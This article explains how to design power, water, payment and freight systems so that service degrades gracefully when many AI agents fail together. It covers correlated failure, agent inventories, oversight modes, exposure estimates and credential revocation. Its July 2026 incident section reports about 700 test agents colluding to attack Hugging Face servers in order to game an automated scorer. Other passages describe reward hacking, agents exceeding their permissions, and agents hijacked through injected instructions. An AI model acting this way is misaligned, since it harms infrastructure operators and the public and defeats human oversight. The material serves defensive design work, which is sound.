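# Designing critical infrastructure to limit the damage when AI agents misbehave

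## What graceful degradation means and why many agents failing together is different

Graceful degradation is the loss of service in planned steps when parts of a system fail, so that the least essential functions go first and the essential ones continue. TechTarget's computing dictionary entry, *graceful degradation*, gives its purpose as preventing catastrophic failure. Engineers have long designed for it, but AI agents give it new importance in critical infrastructure, meaning the power grids, payment systems, freight and communications networks on which most other activity depends. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools or interfaces. Operators are starting to let agents act in critical infrastructure, and agents run by outsiders can reach it too. One faulty agent is manageable, much like one faulty pump, but the failure of thousands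 of agents in the same hour is harder to manage, and few engineers planned for that when they built the infrastructure now in use.

### Stopping safely and carrying on with less

A traffic light is a small example of graceful degradation. A computer called the controller times the signals, and a separate device called a conflict monitor checks them. Arizona's transport department calls this device a watchdog in Lopez (2024), *Geeking out on traffic signals*. If the monitor detects an unsafe condition, such as a green light for two streams of traffic that would collide, it overrides the controller and sets every signal flashing, as MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023) explains. Under the Texas rule in TxDOT's *Section 4*, a malfunctioning signal should flash red on all sides. Drivers then treat the junction as a set of stop signs and take turns. Fewer cars get through each minute, but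 the junction stays open. This depends on the monitor not sharing the controller's faults and on drivers already knowing what flashing red means.

The controller fails safe because it stops controlling the lights and leaves them in a state that does little harm, while the junction keeps operating in reduced form. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) surveys how engineers use such terms and finds disagreement. Most writers call a system "fail-safe" if it moves to a defined safe state after a failure, and "fail-degraded" if it continues with reduced performance. "Fail-operational" usually means continuing at full performance, though some authors use it for a system that keeps up only a minimal service. A contract or safety case that relies on one of these words therefore needs to define it. *System Reliability Engineering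 in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) gives a driverless car as an example of degraded operation: if the main navigation system fails, the car slows down and continues, or moves somewhere safer, instead of simply stopping.

A factory robot can usually freeze without hurting anyone, but a power grid can't stop safely, because water pumps, telephone masts and hospitals lose their electricity. A payment system that halts leaves people unable to buy food. Such services have to degrade rather than stop, even if many of their components can fail safe. Similarly, switching off an AI agent is often the safest way to deal with the agent itself, but it may endanger the service if no replacement is ready to do its work.

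### What agents can do in infrastructure

An agent with the right interfaces can place orders with suppliers, send payments, change equipment settings, and write and deploy code. Operators in some sectors have gone much further than others in using AI this way, and electricity companies have been cautious. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported in October that utilities use AI to rank maintenance jobs and forecast demand. These uses are largely advisory, and a person still acts on the result. The article also reported that uneven or unauditable output holds back wider use, and one expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) described a use closer to operations, in which the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage the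 grid and support operators in real time. Driverless taxis already operate on public streets in large numbers.

An operator that is cautious about using AI agents can still be harmed by someone else's agent, which can get into its systems without permission. The July 2026 incident described below began in one company's test system and reached another company's servers.

### Four ways agents misbehave at scale

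A fleet is all the agents that share a model, an operator or a controlling system, and can therefore fail together. In the simplest case, every member makes the same error, or responds in the same unsuitable way, at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests spiked, creating a backlog and slow replies that added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and brought cars back to its depots in waves. Waymo had written the confirmation rule when the fleet was younger. The rule was prudent for any single car and had worked in smaller outages. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk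 in emergencies* (2025) noted that hundreds of frozen cars would be much worse during an earthquake or a fire.

Misaligned goals, ones the operator did not intend, are harder to see from outside. A utility might tell its maintenance agents to reduce open fault reports, and the agents might learn to close reports without arranging repairs. The number of open reports would fall at every substation while the equipment got worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers never meant to allow. It is a problem for the people in charge because they monitor the same number that the agents have made unreliable.

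A compromised agent is one that an attacker steers through its inputs, credentials or software. For example, a freight company might have agents that read booking messages and release containers. An attacker who put false instructions in messages that all of them read could send cargo to the wrong haulier at a dozen ports in one morning. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, lists several ways one attack could disrupt many agents in a short time, including malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent and flaws in the protocols that nearly all agents use.

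Harm can also come from agents that each follow their instructions correctly. During the San Francisco blackout, some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult for a company that handles each car independently. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* divides these failures into miscoordination, conflict between incompatible goals, and collusion against the interests of users or society. Testing agents one at a time will not find these failures, because no single agent is at fault. A software update can fix a shared error, and withdrawing credentials can cut off a hijacked agent, but a jam of correctly working agents requires rules about how many may act in the same place at once.

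### Why the usual arithmetic misleads

Engineers make systems reliable mainly by adding spares. This assumes that faults are mostly independent, so that a worn bearing in one pump doesn't make the next pump fail. Suppose ten controllers each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten are down together is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten run the same model and the conditions that make it fail reach all of them at once, they fail together 1% of the time.

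| Controllers failing at the same moment | Ten independent controllers | Ten controllers on one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 99% |
| Exactly one | 9.1% | 0% |
| Two or more | 0.4% | 1% |
| All ten | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 100 |

In both columns, an average of one tenth of a controller is out of action at any moment. The shared model has more time with no failures, so an operator comparing maintenance logs would probably prefer it. But if the service needs seven of its ten controllers to run, the shared model brings it down one time in a hundred, compared with about one time in 500,000 for independent faults.

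A common-mode failure is the failure of many components at once from one shared cause. A cascade is a failure that causes further failures in connected systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against confusing the two in critical infrastructure, because services may fail at the same time from a shared weakness without one bringing down another. Separating systems helps against a cascade but does little against a common-mode failure if the separated systems run the same model.

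Reliability engineers account for shared causes with a standard correction, the beta factor, which treats a fraction of each component's failures as common to all of them. Even if only a tenth of the failures in the example were shared, all ten controllers would fail together about one time in a thousand. The fraction is hard to choose for AI agents. Identical agents do not always err together, because they may see different inputs. But *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the failure correlation of a fleet on one base model near one, and concludes that a bank should set aside money for the sum of its agents' losses, with no discount for having many agents. It also counts prompt templates, tool definitions and reference documents as shared dependencies, any of which can cause two agents to fail together.

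Buying agents from several suppliers may not stop them from failing together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would allow. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, kept the 48 programs that passed a screening test, and ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the shared faults lay in difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

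Diversity still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 in a million, and about two thirds of the trios never failed. That is a worthwhile gain for little money, but it is far short of the textbook prediction. If faults had been independent at those rates, an average trio would have failed less than once in the million.

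Using different models may help less as models become more capable. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two strong models from different companies were more alike in their failures than two weak models from the same company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites similar evidence that errors become more correlated as capability rises, and applies it to security, where a model that writes, defends and tests the same software tends to miss the same flaw each time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a small number of models already underpin applications in health care, finance and education, so one fault can spread to everything built on them. Simulated markets and a missile-launch exercise are quite different from a control room, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for agents running infrastructure.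 Until someone does, a designer can reasonably use several models but should not calculate the chance of them all failing by multiplying their failure rates, because that assumes the failures are independent.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

The largest documented case of agents misbehaving together happened during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. Agents in the test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to the records. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is the best source on the scale of the incident. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart exchanged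 more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, so this was a case of misaligned goals, with no outside attacker directing them.

The speed of recruitment matters most for infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents active in the exchange during the attack, over 90% quickly took part, although each had its own task and many recorded in their reasoning that the activity was out of bounds. Treating them as 533 independent safeguards against one another would have been a bad mistake. The figure does not isolate the effect of a shared model, because the agents were also persuading each other. It also excludes most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, which never joined the exchange. The investigators had six days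 on site, and their counts are approximate.

Detection was slow. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. It found on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day. The attack had faded long before then, which Wijk and colleagues attribute mostly to the end of many of the agents' runs and to disappointing results.

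A useful measure here is time to stop, which runs from the first harmful action to the last and includes the time needed to detect the problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision. In the Hugging Face incident, better alarms alone would not have shortened it enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that an internal team noticed forbidden behaviour in May, and that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, after which on-call staff decided that the test could continue. By 4 July the agents' activity had knocked out an internal software service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Staff repaired it and resumed testing, unaware of what their colleagues had seen in May.

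That history gives some weight to the argument in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) that such words draw attention away from management's decisions while a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating. People at OpenAI chose to let the test continue, and an employee quoted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) said the company did not monitor its test systems by default. "Misaligned" is still a useful description of what the agents did, but it does not settle who should have prevented it.

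The attack hit no essential service. Axios reported that the agents reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI said its customers' data and the availability of its products were unaffected. The attack is therefore evidence of how fast agents can gather and how long a well-equipped company can take to notice, but only indirect evidence of what would happen in a power grid. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy and so has a commercial interest in the subject, argued in POWER Magazine that infrastructure operators should treat this and similar incidents as near-misses. Simonovich's reason is that AI can now find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while companies that run critical infrastructure take months to discover an intrusion and recover from it.

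## Deciding what must keep running and where agents may act

Designing for graceful degradation begins with deciding which functions a service can lose. A water company can go a month without sending bills, but it can't safely supply water that it hasn't disinfected. Once managers have decided this, they can work out which AI agents could do serious damage and how much freedom to give each one.

### Listing what must survive

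The work has five steps:

1. List the essential functions, meaning those whose loss would endanger people or stop other services.
2. Set a minimum service level for each, which is the smallest amount of the service that must continue during a failure.
3. Set a maximum tolerable outage, which is the longest the function can stop before the harm becomes unacceptable.
4. List every agent that can affect the function, whoever runs it.
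5. Mark the actions that nobody can undo.

An imaginary water company might fill in the list as follows, with illustrative figures.

| Function | Minimum service level | Maximum tolerable outage | Agents that can affect it | Actions nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinfection | Full treatment of all water supplied | None while water flows | Dosing software built into a vendor's controller | Releasing untreated water |
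| Pumping | Enough pressure for hospitals, fire hydrants and drinking | 4 hours (the reserve in the tanks) | An agent that moves pumping to hours when power is cheap | Draining the tanks |
| Buying chemicals | Enough deliveries to keep treatment going | 10 days (the stock on site) | Purchasing agents; suppliers' sales agents | Paying a fraudulent account |
| Billing | None | 30 days | Customer service agents | Deleting records that have no backup |

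How long an outage can be tolerated usually depends on a reserve, such as water in a tank or cash in an account. Operators have to stop the agents and restore the service within that time. If a water company can tolerate a four-hour outage and needs 150 minutes to stop agents that are interfering with its pumps, its staff have 90 minutes left to get water moving again.

Staff can keep a service running by hand, but often not for long. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. A company whose recovery plan assumes two weeks of manual work should check that it can keep going that long.

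The list of agents should include software that arrives inside other products. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, recommends an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them. Some operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, now comes with AI built in, and that AI may need an internet connection to work. CISA advises buyers to ask vendors where their models run and to negotiate the right to switch AI features off.

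Outsiders' agents are harder to list, because the operator doesn't know who runs them or how many there are. It can instead list the places where they could get in and the functions they could reach from there. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported that the agency had responded to many incidents in which attackers used AI agents, including some at critical infrastructure organisations. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) described a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models got from the edge of a network to its industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The test took place in an isolated laboratory, so the time might differ in a working plant.

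Someone also has to be responsible for the list. After a 2024 workshop with infrastructure operators, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that responsibility for AI risk was often unclear within companies. One participant described it as a "hot potato" that senior executives passed around.

### Where AI sits in an industrial system

Engineers commonly describe industrial systems with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels, from the devices that touch the physical process up to the company's business networks. The model helps engineers decide which systems should be able to communicate. The December 2025 guidance, which CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with seven other agencies, uses the model to show where AI typically fits.

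| Purdue level | What it contains | Examples of AI use in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1: Local controllers | Devices that regulate one process | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: Local supervision | Control screens and software for one process or production line | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
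| 3: Site supervision | Systems covering a whole site, including its operating records | Predicting maintenance needs; recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Corporate computing | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of data from the lower levels |

Predictive models are therefore typical of levels 0 to 3, while large language models and the agents built on them mostly belong at levels 4 and 5. The table describes usual and possible practice and does not forbid anything, but elsewhere the agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models can invent plausible but false information. They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and keeping a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control.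 Where AI needs operating data, CISA prefers that the plant send the data out so the AI system has no permanent connection into the plant.

Keeping an agent at level 4 limits its connections, but it can still influence the plant through the people who read its advice. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues give an example in *SoK* (2026), a review of how advanced AI changes security risks in infrastructure. A grid operator uses a vendor's AI assistant that searches manuals and incident records. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts the recommendation, which puts stress on neighbouring systems. The assistant contributed to this without access to any switch, so an inventory of agents that can affect a function should include those that only give advice.

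### Low-risk tasks first, and the case for going further

In May 2026 ASD's ACSC and agencies from the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) published guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They say that until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including abolishing low-value processes.

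To decide which tasks are low-risk, ASD's ACSC advises classifying each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easy it is to reverse. High-impact actions need a person's approval beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. Reversibility often depends on speed and scale. For example, a bank may be able to recall one payment within the hour but not 100,000.

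Supporters of wider use argue that caution is also risky. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report that drew on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argues that attackers using AI are moving faster than traditional defences can, and calls for policies that help operators use AI to defend industrial equipment. Many operators seem interested but have not deployed AI widely. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey, co-sponsored by two security vendors, in which 87.7% of respondents were using, testing or planning AI for industrial cybersecurity, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one security function.

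Some engineers want agents to do much more. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026) proposes agents that write control programs, work with other agents and start maintenance procedures themselves. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) proposes safeguarding a similar design with fixed conditions, deadlines and fallback rules that determine whether an AI output affects the equipment, so a model need not control every physical action. For example, a pump controller might accept a suggested speed only if it was within a safe range and arrived on time.

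This is a reasonable answer to the worry about unpredictable models directly running machines. However, an agent that writes a controller's program still acts on the equipment, just with a delay. If 20 sites install programs written by one model, all 20 may share a flaw that shows up only in unusual weather. The delay gives engineers a chance to test each program before installing it and to keep the old version ready. Even with those checks, writing the control program for a treatment works is hardly a low-risk task in the sense of the May guidance.

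### Four kinds of human oversight

Between banning agents and letting them run freely, there are several ways to involve people. Puneet Sharma and Christer Pursiainen of UiT The Arctic University of Norway describe four in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026):

- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts without routine human involvement, within preset safety limits. This suits tasks for which people are too slow, such as balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds.
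- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt or take over. Predictive maintenance is an example.
- **Human in the loop:** the system can't proceed until a person approves. This suits decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service after a failure.
- **Human in command:** people set the goals, limits and thresholds for escalation, and AI works only within them. This suits crises that require political or ethical choices.

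Sharma and Pursiainen expect one service to use several of these at once and to switch between them. The water company could let software adjust pump speeds by itself but require approval before anyone or anything drains a tank.

The example of the power grid supports fast automation, but not necessarily AI agents. Protective relays have long acted in a fraction of a second without AI, and the small predictive models at level 1 of the Purdue model can also work quickly. A large language model is usually slower and less predictable than either.

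Human approval has the opposite problem, because it becomes impractical when there are many decisions. If 2,000 agents each propose one payment a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to check each payment, the company needs 1,000 people checking payments. San Francisco's robotaxis reached a similar limit during the 2025 blackout, when their requests for human confirmation piled up. Approval works best for actions that are rare and hard to reverse. For frequent, small actions, a company needs to know how much total harm they could cause before someone stops them.

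### Estimating the exposure

A first estimate of that harm is a simple multiplication:

**exposure = agents × actions per minute × average loss per action × time to stop (in minutes)**

Suppose a company's 2,000 purchasing agents start paying false invoices, each making one $500 payment a minute. The company loses $1 million a minute, or $150 million if the payments continue for 150 minutes.

A fleet cap limits what all the agents together can spend. With a cap of $2 million an hour, released evenly, the agents can spend only $5 million in those two and a half hours. Without a cap, the company would have to detect the problem and stop the agents within five minutes to get the same result. A cap limits the loss even before anyone notices the problem. It also limits legitimate purchases, so the company needs to know how much it spends in a busy hour.

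The rate in the formula should be the fastest the agents can act, because a faulty or hijacked agent may not keep to its normal pace. An agent that usually makes three payments a day may be able to make one a minute. The average loss should exclude money the company can recover. If banks could recall 60% of the false payments by value, the average loss would fall from $500 to $200 and the exposure from $150 million to $60 million. For physical services, the loss might be the number of customers cut off. An average can hide a rare but disastrous action, so irreversible actions need a separate estimate.

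The formula tends to overestimate direct losses, since it assumes that every agent goes wrong at once and continues until stopped. It underestimates cascades, because it assumes that the thousandth harmful action does no more harm than the first, and that the harm ends when the agents stop. If false payments used up the water company's cash, its chemical supplier might halt deliveries. Treatment would then fail when stocks ran out ten days later, long after somebody had switched off the purchasing agents.

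As a rough correction, suppose each dollar of loss causes another *k* dollars of loss in connected systems, and those losses cause further losses at the same rate. If *k* is below 1, the total loss is the direct loss divided by (1 − *k*). A direct loss of $150 million becomes $300 million when *k* is 0.5 and $1.5 billion when *k* is 0.9. If *k* reaches 1, losses keep growing until someone separates the systems or everything of value in them is lost.

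Nobody has a reliable value of *k* for AI agents in infrastructure, and it probably rises with the size of the initial failure. Sharma and Pursiainen note that small disruptions can grow disproportionately in tightly connected systems, and that electricity and communications networks often spread them. There is little direct evidence about AI. Of the sources Thapa and colleagues reviewed, only 23 dealt with failures spreading between systems, compared with 157 on the new capabilities AI gives attackers and defenders. The formula is still useful for comparing fleets and finding the ones that most need limits, provided nobody treats its result as the worst case.

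### How the inventory goes wrong

The number of agents in the formula comes from the inventory, which may leave some out. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. Some may have been confident because they had just found the missing ones. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reported that the survey covered 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and was commissioned by Token Security, a security company. The respondents came from many kinds of organisations, so the figure for infrastructure operators could be higher or lower.

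Some unknown agents come from staff who use AI tools without permission, for example to troubleshoot equipment or write code. Others appear because agents can create more agents to handle parts of a task. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping a registry of agents and regularly comparing it with those running. This is difficult for many organisations because they can't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) puts their share at 68%.

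An inventory can also list an agent but describe it wrongly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), another survey commissioned by a security vendor, found that 53% of organisations reported agents exceeding their intended permissions. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. An inventory that listed only "procurement agent" would not show this risk, so it also needs to record what the agent can reach, which tools it uses and who relies on its results.

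Vendors can make a correct entry out of date without telling anyone. An update might replace the model inside a product, or let a feature that used to only make recommendations start carrying them out. Either change would in effect give the operator a new agent, even though the product and supplier stayed the same. Contracts can require notice of such changes and let the operator decide when to turn on new features, so that it can repeat its assessment before the new version goes live.

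Counting agents by supplier can hide how many would fail together. Suppose the 2,000 purchasing agents came from three suppliers, the largest providing 800. A fault in that supplier's own software would expose the company to a loss of $60 million. If all three suppliers used the same underlying model, a fault in the model could affect all 2,000 agents and bring the potential loss back to $150 million. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared software libraries and update channels can also cause agents from different suppliers to fail together, and that tools for listing an AI product's components are still immature, so an operator may not be able to trace every shared dependency. If a supplier won't disclose which model it uses, the cautious choice is to count its agents as part of the largest fleet.

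## Identifying agents and revoking their access

An inventory of agents is of limited use if a company's systems can't recognise those agents when they make requests. A payment system that checks only for a valid login can't tell a listed purchasing agent from an unlisted one, or from an employee. If it can tell them apart, staff can revoke one faulty agent's access and leave the others working. Revoking access means withdrawing the agent's credentials so that other systems refuse its requests.

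Most proposals for identifying AI agents adapt the methods computers have used for decades to check the identity of people and ordinary programs. An agent's behaviour is a poor guide to its identity. The survey *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the same prompt may lead to different actions each time. Standards bodies have mostly chosen to treat an agent like any other running program and give it a cryptographic identity.

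### Checking one request

Suppose one of the water company's 2,000 purchasing agents has to pay a $500 invoice for chlorine. A careful design would check the payment in six steps:

1. The agent proves its identity with a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. Each agent has its own key.
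2. A credential service looks up the public key in the company's registry, which lists the agent's owner, role, model and status. If the key isn't there, the service refuses the request.
3. The service reads a signed delegation, in which the purchasing manager allows this agent to pay approved chemical suppliers up to $1,000 per invoice until the end of the month.
4. The service issues a token, which is a signed digital pass. This one lasts five minutes, names both the agent and the manager, and carries the limits in the delegation.
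5. The agent sends the token and the invoice to the payment system, which checks the signature, the expiry time, the supplier and the amount.
6. The payment system records the agent, the manager, the payment and the decision in a log that the agent can't alter. When the manager pays an invoice personally, the entry names no agent.

The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC recommends most of these measures, including refusing any agent or key missing from the registry. One of its examples shows why the fifth step must happen every time. A customer support agent checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on its old approvals to reach sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

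*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes how agents often impersonate their users, for example by operating a web browser under the user's login. The outside service then can't tell whether the user or the agent acted. A token that names both shows the service, from the first request, that the agent is acting for the user.

The limits in a delegation should be formal rules that ordinary software can enforce. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, warn against relying on plain-language instructions, because a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. They suggest that a language model translate the manager's instruction into a formal rule, which the manager reviews before it takes effect. They concede that the manager may miss a subtle error in the translation, especially in a long set of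 rules.

### When someone tricks a trusted agent

A payment can pass all six steps and still be fraudulent. In the May guidance's procurement example, the attacker sends carefully worded requests to an agent whose key is genuine and whose permissions cover the payments. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a trusted program into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates code. A user without access to a company's billing file got the compiler, which had access, to overwrite it.

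One remedy is to check the permissions of whoever made the request as well as the agent's. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and can write to any file. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. If the agent had to pass on the insider's identity with each action, the computer could block the deletion because the insider lacked permission to delete the logs.

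This doesn't help if the false instruction is hidden in an invoice, because the token would still name the purchasing manager, who is allowed to make payments. A narrower delegation would limit the damage, for example by letting the agent pay only bank accounts that an employee had already approved. An attacker could still cause a wrong payment, but only to an existing supplier.

### How long a revoked agent can keep acting

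Suppose staff mark an agent as revoked at 10:00. The credential service immediately stops renewing the agent's token, but a one-hour token issued at 9:59 stays valid until 10:59. Many services verify tokens offline, by checking the signature and expiry time without contacting the registry, so they would accept the agent's payments for another 59 minutes. Five-minute tokens would cut the delay to five minutes at most, but agents would have to renew them twelve times as often.

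The table applies this to the earlier example, in which all 2,000 agents pay false invoices at a combined rate of $1 million a minute until staff revoke them all at once. It assumes that renewals are spread evenly and that each agent renews only when its token expires.

| | One-hour tokens | Five-minute tokens | Registry check on every payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay after revocation | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | Almost none |
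| Expected loss after revocation | $30 million | $2.5 million | Almost none |
| Requests to the credential service or registry | 33 a minute | 400 a minute | 2,000 a minute |
| Agents cut off by the end of a ten-minute outage of those systems | One in six | All | All |

Faster revocation makes a company more dependent on its registry. The company can ease this tradeoff by using longer-lived tokens for routine actions and checking the registry for payments that are large or hard to recover. Agents can also renew their tokens early. If they renewed one-hour tokens every 30 minutes, the renewal service could fail for almost half an hour without cutting any agent off, although revocation could still take an hour.

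Revocation can also take effect late if a service has stored an earlier approval or a bank is already processing a payment. Sub-agents can outlast the agent that created them. If an agent gives a sub-agent a one-hour token one minute before its own one-hour token expires, the sub-agent may still be active almost two hours after the first token was issued. ASD's ACSC recommends an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants for every delegation. A sub-agent's token should expire no later than its parent's, and revoking the parent's token should also revoke the sub-agent's. A company can measure its actual delay by revoking a test agent's access and timing how long any system still accepts its requests.

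Faster revocation shortens only the last part of the time it takes to stop an agent, after people have detected the problem and decided what to do. If detection and decision take 90 minutes, replacing access tokens that last an hour with ones that last five minutes cuts the longest possible total from 150 minutes to 95. Shorter-lived tokens would have made little difference in the July 2026 incident, when OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack to discover that its own agents were responsible.

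### The main designs and how widely they are used

Several research groups want agents to carry identifiers that work across many services. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and argues that identifiers are most warranted where a system could have a large impact, as in financial transactions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds that an identifier could link to the person or company behind the agent, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner, and to certificates about the agent's properties, such as which tools it can use.

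A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. The 2025 paper cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. One study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

South and colleagues extend two login standards already used across the internet. OAuth lets a user give one service limited access to another, and OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is. Their version uses three tokens, describing the user, the agent and the delegation. The user signs the delegation token, which contains digital fingerprints of the other two, so nobody can attach it to a different agent undetected. The delegation token also gives an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has revoked it.

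Signed web requests are a simpler way to identify agents. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key on its website, and the agent signs each request it sends to other sites. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a standard for these signatures in 2024. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can verify such signatures. The signatures usually identify the company that runs the agent, but not the user it is working for or what that user has allowed.

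*Provable Authority* (2026) compares payment companies' schemes for authorizing agents, which include signed payment mandates. It also proposes a stricter design that checks whether an agent's authority is still valid each time the agent uses it, then issues a single-use credential. This design would suit a water company's irreversible actions better than its routine purchases.

| Design | What a service can learn | Main gap | Use in late 2026 |
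|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth and OpenID Connect | Which user granted access, and to what | A token for one service can't link an agent's actions across services | Widespread; also the main way of authorising agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol |
| SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs | Which program is calling | Doesn't by itself show who delegated the task | Established for ordinary software; an option for agents |
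| Signed web requests | Which company runs the agent | Usually omits the user and the limits | Some commercial agents and web security services |
| Delegation tokens from South and colleagues | The user, the agent and the limits | Outside services must enforce the limits | Research proposal |
| Agent identifiers from Chan and colleagues | The instance, its owner and its certificates | Useful only if other parties recognise them | Research proposal |

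The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to turn existing standards into practical advice for agents. In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. Drawing on them, Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, described many of the challenges as the same ones that have troubled identity systems for decades. NIST followed this in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In mid-November the project was still inviting comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the NIST centre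 responsible. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

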